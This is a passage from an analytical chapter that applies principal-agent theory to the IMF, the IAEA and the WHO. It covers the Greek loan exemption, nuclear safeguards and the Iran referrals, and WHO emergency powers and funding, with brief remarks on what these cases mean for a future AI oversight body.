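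The staff could not say that Greece passed, because they judged its debt sustainable on balance but found the uncertainties too great to call this highly probable. A restructuring would have imposed losses on European banks, many of them French and German. The European Central Bank and leading euro-area governments opposed it, fearing that panic would spread to other countries.

The staff report therefore included an exemption that would allow the IMF to make a very large loan despite serious doubts about a country's debt if there was a high risk of the crisis spreading across borders. The exemption changed general policy, but it appeared inside the proposal for Greece, and the Board approved both on Sunday, May 9, 2010. Directors from several countries outside the euro area, including Brazil and Switzerland, questioned the lack of a restructuring, but they did not stop the loan.

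Greece restructured its privately held debt in 2012, and bondholders lost more than half of the face value. By then many creditors had been repaid in full. An IMF evaluation in 2013 concluded that an earlier restructuring would have been better for Greece, although the euro-area governments would not have accepted it.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Board rather than the Managing Director, published its own review in 2016. It found that management had followed the rules on early Board involvement only as a formality, and had changed the lending policy without the careful review such decisions normally receive. It also found that working with the European Commission and the European Central Bank had exposed the staff's technical judgments to political pressure from an early stage. The office did not claim that a better process would have produced a different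 decision.

The staff did not disobey an instruction, because the Board, their principal, approved the exemption. But approval is a poor safeguard against agency slack if Directors have little time to consider a policy change buried in an urgent loan proposal. Management used its control of the draft to get approval for a change that the Board might have debated at length if it had been proposed separately.

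However, the decision does not look like slippage by the staff, because slippage would have produced the policy they preferred. Their doubts about the debt were a reason to restructure it, but the IMF did what the euro-area governments wanted instead. Those governments had seats on the Board, worked with the IMF through the European institutions, and were providing €80 billion of the €110 billion. They therefore had influence both as shareholders and as outside lenders of the kind Gould describes. The United States also feared a wider crisis and supported the rescue.

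Management may have had its own reasons to agree. Demand for IMF loans had been low before the 2008 financial crisis, and a European rescue gave the organization a central role again. This motive would have led to the same decision as European pressure, so we cannot rule it out from the outcome. The Greek loan looks mainly like a case of some principals controlling the IMF at the expense of others, and the way management handled the Board made this easier. Non-European members shared the risk of a loan that broke the previous rules, although Greece eventually repaid the IMF in full.

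The case also extends Stone's account of informal governance. In his data, which end in 2002, the United States was usually the only active participant, apart from France and Britain in parts of Africa. In 2010, European governments had the strongest interest in the borrower and much of the influence over its program.

### Quotas and the Board since 2016

The American veto helped to end the exemption. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double the quotas and give emerging economies a larger share of the votes. The reform could not take effect without the United States, and Congress held it up for five years. Congress approved the reform in December 2015 but tied its approval to ending the exemption. The Executive Board removed the exemption on January 20, 2016, and the reform's changes to the Board took effect six days later.

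Under the replacement rule, a country whose debt is probably sustainable, but not with high probability, can still receive a large loan if other financing improves its prospects. For instance, its creditors might agree to wait longer for repayment. The staff kept some discretion in uncertain cases but can no longer lend on a large scale simply because a crisis might spread.

The 2016 reform also ended the right of the five largest shareholders to appoint their own Directors. All Directors are now elected, though a large member still has enough votes to elect one by itself. In November 2024 the Board grew from 24 Directors to 25 to give sub-Saharan Africa a third seat, which added another voice for the region in discussions but no additional votes.

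The next quota agreement avoided a dispute over members' shares. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, then a senior US Treasury official, backed a quota increase for all members, as Trends MENA reported. That December the governors approved a 50 percent increase in proportion to existing quotas, which would give the IMF more permanent money but leave the American veto intact. In October 2026 the IMF still listed the US quota at its pre-agreement level of 82,994 million SDR (the IMF's unit of account). The increase would raise it to about 124,500 million.

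The United States has openly pressed the IMF to change its priorities. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for closer scrutiny of the exchange-rate and other government policies behind global trade imbalances, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He said the United States remained committed to a quota-based IMF, but that it must speak out on this issue "or risk being sidelined".

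## The International Atomic Energy Agency: discretion to inspect, not to punish

The IMF can stop lending to a government that breaks its conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has no comparable leverage over the countries it inspects. Its staff have wide discretion over where to look and what to conclude, but very little over the response to their findings. Proposals for an AI inspectorate often take the IAEA as their model.

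### The Agency's contract

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in 1957. The Agency was originally meant to supply nuclear materials and technical help to countries that accepted safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that guard against diversion. Brown (2009) explains in *Measuring Delegation* that members never gave the Agency enough resources to do this. Instead, countries that exported nuclear technology made IAEA safeguards a condition of sale.

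The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) greatly enlarged the agency's inspection work in 1970. Every party without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) do not have to. They could support intrusive inspections knowing that other countries would bear most of the burden.

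All members, about 180 states, belong to the General Conference, which approves the budget but can't amend it. A 35-state Board of Governors does most of the governing. It approves safeguards agreements, appoints inspectors and judges whether states have complied. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next Board, mostly countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. In the early 1970s members expanded the Board to 34 seats, and Brown reports that they did so to give the states facing the heaviest inspections more control over the secretariat.

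The Board prefers consensus, but a simple majority can decide most questions. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget but has only one of the 35 votes, and no state has a veto. Hawkins and colleagues would expect powerful states to give such a body little authority, and they did give it little authority over enforcement. The Board can cut off the Agency's technical help and ask for the return of materials the Agency has supplied, and the General Conference can suspend a country's membership rights if the Board recommends it. Only the UN Security Council, where five nuclear powers have vetoes, can order all states to impose sanctions.

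The Board appoints the Director General by a two-thirds majority for a renewable four-year term, and the General Conference confirms the choice. The Director General hires the staff. The Board must approve the most senior appointments but rarely objects. Until the mid-1990s a government could also veto the hiring of its own citizens.

Members must pay their share of the regular budget, and many also make voluntary contributions. According to Brown, these contributions support work, including safeguards, that a majority of the Board would not fund. Donors can therefore act as separate principals for part of the Agency's work, even though they share control of its mandate.

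### Iraq, North Korea and the wider powers of 1997

States tightly restricted the inspectors at first. When Japan asked for the first safeguards in the 1950s, the Board negotiated the terms itself and found the task unexpectedly contentious. In 1961 it told the secretariat to negotiate future agreements within a framework the Board had approved. Inspectors still needed the host country's approval, had to describe each visit in advance and could not move freely once they arrived.

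The model agreement that the Board approved for NPT members in 1971 limits routine inspections to agreed points that declared material passes through. But it also provides for special inspections, which let the Agency request access to other places if it considers a state's information inadequate. The state is supposed to agree, and if it refuses, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and demand it.

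Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, UN and IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at the same center. The agency's staff had mostly done what states had asked them to do, which was to account for declared material. They could have requested a special inspection, but they had little information to justify one and no sign that the Board wanted them to search for undeclared activity.

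The Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections in 1992, and North Korea soon tested that right. That year North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to store waste from plutonium separation. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused. The Board viewed the American images at a closed meeting and backed Blix.

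North Korea then announced that it would leave the NPT, and on April 1 the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate. In 1994 the United States made its own deal with North Korea that froze plutonium production but let North Korea put off the disputed inspections for years. The inspectors never reached the two sites. Blix had used his discretion fully, but he depended on the United States for the pictures, and it then decided that a freeze mattered more than access.

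Special inspections have remained rare. Brown counts only two occasions before 1993 when routine consultations failed to settle the Agency's concerns. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the Agency spent years asking for more access but never formally requested a special inspection. If Syria had refused one, the Board would have had to choose between confronting Syria and looking weak.

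In May 1997 the Board approved a broader contract, the Additional Protocol. A country that signs it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines and exports of equipment. It must also let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. In return, states got stronger confidentiality rules. The Board also authorized an internal unit to analyze public information and intelligence from governments.

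This expansion fits the prediction that discretion rises with uncertainty. States had learned from Iraq that a fixed rule of checking declared material could miss an entire weapons program. But the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the countries that others most want to inspect have the strongest reasons to decline it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025).

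### Brown's index of delegation

Brown tried to measure how much authority states had granted an organization by scoring it on ten indicators and adding up the points. Four indicators cover the services it provides, four its autonomy, and two its resources. In monitoring, for example, an organization earns one point each for choosing the time, place and intrusiveness of routine inspections, another for analyzing the data, and up to three more for special investigations, depending on who can start them.

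| Indicator (maximum score) | IAEA 1958 | IAEA 1990 | IAEA 1998 | IMF 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping the rules (4) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Monitoring (7) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Judging compliance (3) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Enforcement (5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing its own staff (3) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Financial autonomy (6) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Management autonomy (2) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
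| Members' legal obligations (7) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of budget (no fixed limit) | 0.14 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 4.83 |
| Size of staff (no fixed limit) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| Total | 16.85 | 23.17 | 28.65 | 27.46 |

The IAEA gained most of its new authority in the 1990s, when states let it look in more places, use more kinds of evidence and take a larger part in drafting the rules, but its enforcement score did not change. The IMF started at 11.36 in 1948 and ended with nearly the same total as the IAEA, but much more of its score comes from money and staff.

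Brown deliberately scores legal authority here and not its effect, so the totals leave out differences in practical influence. The IMF and the IAEA both score 2 for enforcement because both can deny benefits to members. But a government in a financial crisis may badly need an IMF loan, while few governments that want a bomb will give it up to keep the IAEA's technical help.

Another difficulty is that Brown treats the Board as part of the agent. The power to judge compliance therefore counts toward the IAEA's score, although it belongs to the states on the Board, not the secretariat. The management indicator also seems to be inverted. It should rise as more members are needed to change a decision, but the IAEA gets 0.82 for 1958, when 18 percent of the members were enough. Because the indicator adds less than one point, this makes little difference to the total.

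Brown used the index to test whether international organizations gain authority as their strongest members gain power. In 46 years of data, the IAEA's authority instead rose as the American and Soviet or Russian shares of world military and industrial power fell. Brown therefore rejects the idea that powerful states simply build organizations to suit themselves. The data also did not support the rival idea that states delegate more when the danger is greater, since the number of countries with weapons programs had no clear effect on the IAEA's authority.

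I would not put much weight on the first result.

American power declined gradually over the same decades in which the Agency grew, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Brown warns that some of the results depend on how the analysis controls for time. The United States may also have been willing to see the Agency grow even as its own power declined, since it supplied the images of North Korea and supported the Additional Protocol.

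### ElBaradei and Washington

In early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, arguing partly that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who had succeeded Blix as Director General in 1997, told the Security Council in January that his inspectors had found no evidence of this. In March he reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began days later. After the war, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

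ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005, and the United States opposed a third. It cited a guideline that heads of UN organizations should serve no more than two terms. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials were searching intercepts of his calls with Iranian diplomats for something to use against him.

The United States failed to block the Director General's reappointment, although the appointment rule favored opponents. A Director General needs two-thirds of the Board, so 12 of the 35 members could have blocked him. The United States could not assemble that many, and no rival candidate came forward. In June 2005 it dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him by consensus. He and the Agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

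ElBaradei's reports were not slack by Tierney's standard, because the Board as a group had never told him to support the American case. The United States was one angry member of a collective principal. It also wanted the Board's help against Iran at the time, which gave it a reason to avoid a long fight over the Director General.

Screening candidates for director general worked better for the United States than punishment. When ElBaradei retired in 2009, it backed Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, who narrowly won the two-thirds majority he needed. In a cable later published by WikiLeaks, American diplomats reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions. The cable does not prove that he changed any findings, but it suggests why states fight so hard over the appointment.

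### Iran's case, from declaration to referral

A safeguards case starts with the state's own declaration, so the state initially chooses what the Agency sees. Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974, but the Agency later concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places (Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad) that had belonged to a secret program lasting until the early 2000s.

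The secretariat decides which suspicions to pursue. After Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and shared the contents, IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019 that contained uranium particles. But the state still controls access to its sites. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites for months and let them in only after the Board passed a resolution demanding access.

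The Director General then has to describe the evidence. Rafael Grossi, who has held the post since 2019, reported in May 2025 that Iran had not given credible explanations for the particles and that the Agency could not assure the Board that Iran's program was entirely peaceful. He was describing what the inspectors could verify, and did not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

On June 12, 2025, the Board adopted a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate since 2019 (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Nineteen members voted for it, three voted against and 11 abstained (UN News, 2025). The three opponents were Russia, China and Burkina Faso, according to MyJoyOnline.

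Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it put off the report by saying it would decide the timing and content later. It repeated the finding a year later, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but still held back the report. The United States, Britain, France and Germany finally proposed the referral in September 2026. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they called it a mandatory step and praised the Board's patience in postponing it. The Board's legal duty works much like discretion because nobody can compel a majority to vote for a referral.

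The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Davenport and Rostampour think the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Both countries had voted to refer Iran under the same Board procedure in 2006, and the Council went on to impose sanctions.

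The Council's old sanctions had already returned. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, they would come back after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China dispute its validity. The procedure works like an override rule in which the penalty is the default.

### Inspections after the attacks

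Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States joined in (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency later that month. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections (IAEA, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025).

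New American and Israeli strikes began a second war on February 28, 2026. Grossi told the Board in June that the Agency had stopped all field inspections in Iran in February and had just resumed them at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026). In November he reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

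The gap matters most for Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but have been unable to since June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

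Iran accuses the Agency of serving Iran's adversaries. After the June 2025 attacks, Iranian officials said that Grossi's report had prepared the way for them. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament suspended cooperation partly because the Agency had not condemned the attacks. In November 2026 Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

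Grossi replied in interviews in June 2025 that the Agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, and that the decision to attack was political and did not rest on its report. On the day the bombing started, he said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. A year later, in a discussion of regional nuclear safety, he told the Board that the Agency had no "double or triple standards" on such attacks. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that he has also insisted that Iran is legally obliged to grant access.

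The attacks cannot excuse the conduct behind the June 2025 finding, because all of that conduct came before them. Iran has a stronger case about the period since. Grossi objected in general terms to attacks on nuclear sites, but he works for a Board on which the United States sits, and he had no means of protecting a country that let his inspectors in. The secretariat produced the report the Board had requested, and a majority of the Board then acted on it. The evidence does not suggest that the secretariat defied its principals to help Israel or the United States.

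Inspections can also put the inspected country in danger. In June 2025 Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors canceled their visit, which was planned for the day the bombing began, and the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If inspectors found the missing uranium, the Agency would report to a Board that includes the United States, one of the countries that bombed Iran. Confidentiality rules offer limited reassurance, and in November 2026 Iran complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program.

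The four Western powers answer that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran says it will resume full cooperation when legal and practical conditions allow, and its president has tied inspections to a wider diplomatic agreement. The Agency has suggested gradual technical steps in the meantime and says its inspectors could return at short notice.

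## The World Health Organization: emergency powers, earmarked money and exit

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on governments to report disease outbreaks, much as the IAEA relies on them to admit inspectors. A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and trade. The WHO cannot demand entry or punish anyone, but its staff can publish what they know. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, they exceeded their mandate in doing so.

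### SARS and the travel advisories

The World Health Assembly, in which each member has one vote, sets the WHO's policy. Under the International Health Regulations then in force, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the secretariat had no legal authority to publish outbreak information from other sources. It had done so anyway in 1970, when the Director-General announced a cholera outbreak that Guinea refused to report. Cortell and Peterson write that there was little fallout, though by other accounts governments condemned the breach. The secretariat did not exceed the Regulations in this way again for decades.

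WHO staff found another way to learn about outbreaks. In 1997 they began using a network that searched non-governmental sources for signs of disease, including diseases that states were not required to report. The World Health Assembly did not approve the practice until 2001.

In February 2003 the WHO received reports of a new respiratory disease, later named SARS, that seemed to come from Guangdong province in China. China had no duty to report it. WHO officials publicly accused the Chinese government of keeping WHO staff out of the province, issued a global alert on March 12, and then warned travelers to avoid Hong Kong and parts of mainland China. The WHO was seeking the power to make recommendations to governments at the time, and these warnings went further by advising the public directly. Some of its own staff objected, because misjudging the outbreak's severity would damage the organization's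 credibility.

The WHO added Toronto to the list on April 23. In Health Canada's *Update #38* (2003), published the next day, the Canadian government reported 327 probable or suspected cases and 16 deaths, but said the virus was spreading only in specific settings such as hospitals and households. The government called the WHO's data outdated and asked it to withdraw the advisory immediately. PBS NewsHour's *SARS-Related Travel Advisory for Toronto Lifted* (2003) describes strong protest in Canada over the likely economic damage.

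After talks with Canadian officials, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland announced on April 29 that the advisory would end the next day. According to WHO's *Travel advice for Toronto, situation in China* (2003), such decisions depended on the number of cases and on how recently the disease had spread in the community or been carried abroad. Toronto's case count had fallen below WHO's threshold, so the data alone could explain the decision, but the timing is also consistent with Canadian pressure. Ontario's SARS Commission later found that the end of the advisory created a false euphoria and led many people to drop their guard too early. A second wave of infections hit the city in May.

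### Did the staff defy their principals?

Cortell and Peterson treat the SARS response as slippage, which by their test requires staff to act unilaterally, against the intentions of the membership as a whole, and in a way that the members cannot overturn.

The staff probably did not act against the members' intentions. The Assembly had already approved the use of unofficial reports, and it had neither approved nor forbidden travel advisories. When it met in May 2003, a few weeks after the dispute over Toronto, it could have rebuked the staff. Instead it unanimously asked the Director-General to use unofficial reports and to alert other countries to serious threats after informing the government concerned. According to WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), the resolution also confirmed the organization's authority to investigate outbreaks on site when necessary. In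 a separate resolution, members praised WHO's "crucial role" against SARS.

A commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) pointed out that the resolution giving this approval was not binding and mostly reconfirmed what the WHO was already doing. Still, by Tierney's standard, Canada's and China's objections do not establish slack.

Approval after the fact is also weak evidence of what members would have said beforehand. The WHO turned out to be right about SARS. If its advisories had kept travelers away from Toronto over a false alarm, the same governments might have called them an abuse. Members can vote down a budget, but they had no practical way to reverse the effect of the advisories once travelers had canceled their trips. This makes publicity an unusually strong tool for an agent that has few others.

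The staff have rarely used it so aggressively. The chapter *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?* (Cortell and Peterson, 2006) treats the advisories as an exception and argues that even agents capable of slack usually do what their principals intend. Professional loyalty to public health pushes the staff to act independently, but they also know that their organization depends on governments to survive.

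### The 2005 Regulations

Two years after SARS, member states rewrote the WHO's rules. The *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, which took effect in June 2007, require governments to report any event that might be a public health emergency of international concern, whatever the disease. The WHO can act on unofficial reports, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify them. If that government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

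The Director-General decides whether an emergency exists, but must first consult the affected country and a committee of outside experts. The committee must also review the WHO's temporary recommendations, including advice on travel. These recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and governments do not have to follow them.

Scholars disagree about whether this was a gain for the secretariat. Kamradt-Scott (2015), in *Managing Global Health Security*, describes the WHO's authority expanding further after its success against SARS. Benvenisti (2020) argues that states declined to endorse the WHO's approach to SARS when they had the chance. They seem to be emphasizing different parts of the same agreement. States confirmed the WHO's right to collect information without a government's permission, but added procedures it had to follow before using that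 information to issue public advice that could hurt a country's economy.

The expert committee has been a weaker check in practice than on paper. In July 2022, nine of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway, and no government could veto his decision. But concern for its reputation can restrain the WHO where the rules do not. After the 2009 influenza pandemic proved milder than many had feared, critics accused the WHO of raising a false alarm. In 2014, it was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola.

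### Six regional offices

Graham (2014), in *International organizations as collective agents*, argues that the WHO is a collective agent, a bureaucracy made up of several actors that may pursue different aims. Most principal-agent accounts instead treat an organization's staff as a single agent. A collective agent can depart from its principals' wishes even when the principals agree with one another.

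The WHO has a headquarters in Geneva and six regional offices. The governments of each region choose their regional director, whom the Executive Board then formally appoints. The Director-General cannot dismiss regional directors alone. According to Cortell and Peterson, regional directors appoint the field staff in their regions and draft the regional budgets.

Graham argues that this fragmentation weakens the standard controls:

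- **Screening.** The full membership can choose a Director-General who shares its aims, but it has much less say over the six people who run most of the work in countries. Members do not screen the ordinary staff either. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* finds that the WHO has always been able to recruit without their explicit approval.
- **Oversight.** The Assembly has to follow seven offices. When a program fails, each can blame another.
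- **Sanctions.** If members cut the whole budget, they punish the offices that did what they asked along with those that did not.

Graham illustrates the argument with the WHO's efforts to improve national health systems between 1982 and 2008. Few governments object to better health systems, so the case helps separate the effects of fragmentation from those of disagreement among the principals.

One could also describe the regional offices as agents with two sets of principals, since each answers to its own region's governments as well as to the full membership. An office that ignores the Geneva headquarters may be serving the states that elected its director. In that case, states still control the offices but have divided that control among themselves.

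The WHO's regional structure began as a compromise. The Pan American health bureau, founded in 1902, predated the WHO and resisted being absorbed into it, so in the 1940s governments let it become a largely independent regional office and created others alongside it. Hanrieder (2015) finds in *International organization in time* that reformers have repeatedly promised to unify the WHO and ended up fragmenting it further. In Chatham House's *What's the World Health Organization For?*, a director of the Western Pacific office recalls feeling "overwhelmed" by the organization's complexity when he took the job. His successor, Takeshi Kasai, became the first regional director the WHO had ever dismissed, in March 2023, more than a year after staff complaints against him became public.

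The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa supports Graham's argument only in part. Guinea confirmed its outbreak in March, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, when almost 1,800 cases had been reported. The African regional office did little to challenge governments that were playing down the outbreak. But in June some of its officials urged headquarters in Geneva to declare an emergency, and headquarters resisted for fear of damaging relations with those governments. Poor coordination slowed the response, but disobedience by the regional office does not explain the delay in declaring an emergency.

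The members had also weakened the WHO's ability to respond. In 2013 they cut its outbreak and crisis budget for the following two years by 51 percent, and one key emergency department shrank from 90 people to 36. Someone looking only at the result might have mistaken this lack of resources for shirking by the staff.

### Earmarked money

Members pay dues, known as assessed contributions, into a common budget that the Assembly controls. Each country's share depends largely on the size of its economy. Governments, foundations and other donors also make voluntary contributions, which they usually earmark for a particular disease, program or country.

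Dues used to provide most of the WHO's money. Rich countries began to resist increases as developing countries gained a majority in the Assembly and voted for larger budgets. In 1967 the Director-General agreed to limit budget growth rather than risk losing the support of the main donors. In 1989 the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, about a quarter of the regular budget, if the WHO admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as a member. The Director-General persuaded the Assembly to compromise. The United States would probably have lost both arguments under the formal voting rules.

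Donors later got much of what they wanted through voluntary contributions. Cortell and Peterson report that in the early 2000s, dues brought in nearly $900 million over two years and voluntary contributions brought in about $1.3 billion. By 2020–21, dues covered about 16 percent of the WHO's budget. Donors had tightly earmarked nearly nine-tenths of the voluntary money, and about 4 percent of it was fully flexible.

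Earmarking can prevent the staff from carrying out the Assembly's collective decisions. Suppose the Assembly votes to spend 100 units, half on polio and half on disease surveillance. Dues provide 16 units, and donors provide the other 84 but earmark 60 for polio and 24 for surveillance. Even if the staff spend all the dues on surveillance, it gets only 40 units and polio gets 60. Now suppose dues provide 50 units and donors earmark the other 50 in about the same proportions, with 36 for polio and 14 for surveillance. The staff can then spend 36 units of dues on surveillance and 14 on polio, so each program gets the 50 units the Assembly voted for.

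In the first case, the donors, acting as multiple principals, have overridden what the members decided as a collective principal. The staff have not defied the Assembly. The Gates Foundation has long been one of the WHO's largest funders and has financed much of its polio work, but it has no vote in the Assembly.

Earmarking is hard to get rid of because it gives donors tighter control over their money, and some would give less without it. But it leaves the WHO with little to spend on unexpected problems, since nobody has earmarked money for them. After Ebola, members created a contingency fund for emergencies, with a target of $100 million. They rejected the Director-General's proposal to raise dues by 5 percent, so additional money still had to come from voluntary donations.

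COVID-19 changed member states' minds about raising their dues. In May 2022 the World Health Assembly agreed to increase them in stages until they equaled half of the WHO's 2022–23 base budget, which excludes items such as emergency appeals. It aimed to reach that level by 2028–29, or 2030–31 at the latest. Members approved a first increase of 20 percent in 2023 and another in May 2025. Each increase needs a separate decision, so a government that dislikes the WHO's performance can object every two years.

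### COVID-19 and the American withdrawal

On December 31, 2019, WHO staff noticed public reports of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The next day they used their powers under the 2005 Regulations to ask China to verify the reports, and China replied on January 3. The expert committee met on January 22 and 23 but could not agree that there was an emergency. Tedros declared one on January 30.

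WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus publicly praised China's openness, while WHO officials complained privately that China was withholding data, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. President Donald Trump accused the WHO of helping China conceal the COVID-19 outbreak and suspended American funding in April 2020. In July the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave, but President Joe Biden canceled the withdrawal on his first day in office, in January 2021.

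The praise may have been slippage toward China, since the WHO had criticized China openly in 2003 and could have done so again. But it needed Chinese data and access for its experts, and it could not compel either. Its members had also written the rules that required it to consult the affected country first. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency at the January 22 meeting. The panel also blamed the Regulations for slowing the WHO down. Benvenisti goes further, arguing that states never designed the WHO to secure political cooperation during a crisis.

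The panel recommended letting the WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. These proposals would have put into law the boldest steps the WHO took during SARS. Governments adopted neither, though their own review had shown how the existing rules harmed them. They would face a similar choice over emergency powers for an AI authority.

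On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump again ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The order cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states and the size of American payments. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for the current year. The United States declared the withdrawal complete on January 22, 2026, with roughly $260 million in dues unpaid. American officials denied that they had to pay before leaving.

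The United States had given the WHO about $1.28 billion in 2022 and 2023, far more than any other government, and most of it was voluntary. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion originally proposed. That November the WHO expected its workforce to shrink by nearly a quarter, or more than 2,000 posts, by the middle of 2026. Aid cuts by other governments also contributed to these reductions.

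The American threat to leave did not provide the leverage that the theory suggests. The WHO lost American funding, but there is little sign that it moved toward American preferences. The remaining members raised their dues and went ahead with a pandemic treaty that the Trump administration opposed. China promised an extra $500 million over five years. UNESCO took years to change after the United States and Britain left, so it is too early to rule out a similar effect at the WHO. So far the American exit has mainly reduced what the WHO can do, including work the United States had wanted, such as tracking influenza and eradicating polio.

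### New rules without new powers

When the United States announced its withdrawal, governments had finished the first of two planned responses to COVID-19 and were still negotiating the second. The first was a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, which they adopted on June 1, 2024, the last day of that year's Assembly, after talks that had nearly collapsed.

The amendments add a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and needs a coordinated international response. They also require each government to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. But the text enclosed with the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) still defines the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The South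 Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, says the changes give the WHO no new powers.

The amendments would bind any state that did not opt out. Most states had until July 19, 2025, to object, and the United States rejected the amendments the day before. They took effect for most other countries on September 19, 2025, though four countries that had rejected an earlier set of amendments got an extra year. This opt-out rule makes updating the Regulations easier than concluding a new treaty, which binds only the states that join it, but it also lets any state escape a change without persuading the others.

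The second response was the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. It covers areas such as disease surveillance, research, and vaccine supply. According to WHO, a committee of the Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on May 20, 2025.

The treaty's article on the secretariat explicitly denies the WHO's staff and Director-General any authority to change national laws or policies, or to require governments to take measures such as banning travelers, mandating vaccines or ordering lockdowns. The WHO had no such authority before, but opponents in several countries had claimed during the negotiations that the treaty would let it impose lockdowns. Governments wanted to reassure voters, and perhaps also to prevent the staff from stretching an ambiguous mandate in the next emergency, as they had during SARS.

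The agreement is not yet in force because governments postponed its hardest question. Developing countries are reluctant to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens if companies elsewhere will use them to make vaccines that their own people can't get. The agreement therefore envisages a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Participating manufacturers would make a target of 20 percent of their pandemic products available to the WHO as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation. States must settle an annex with the details before they can sign.

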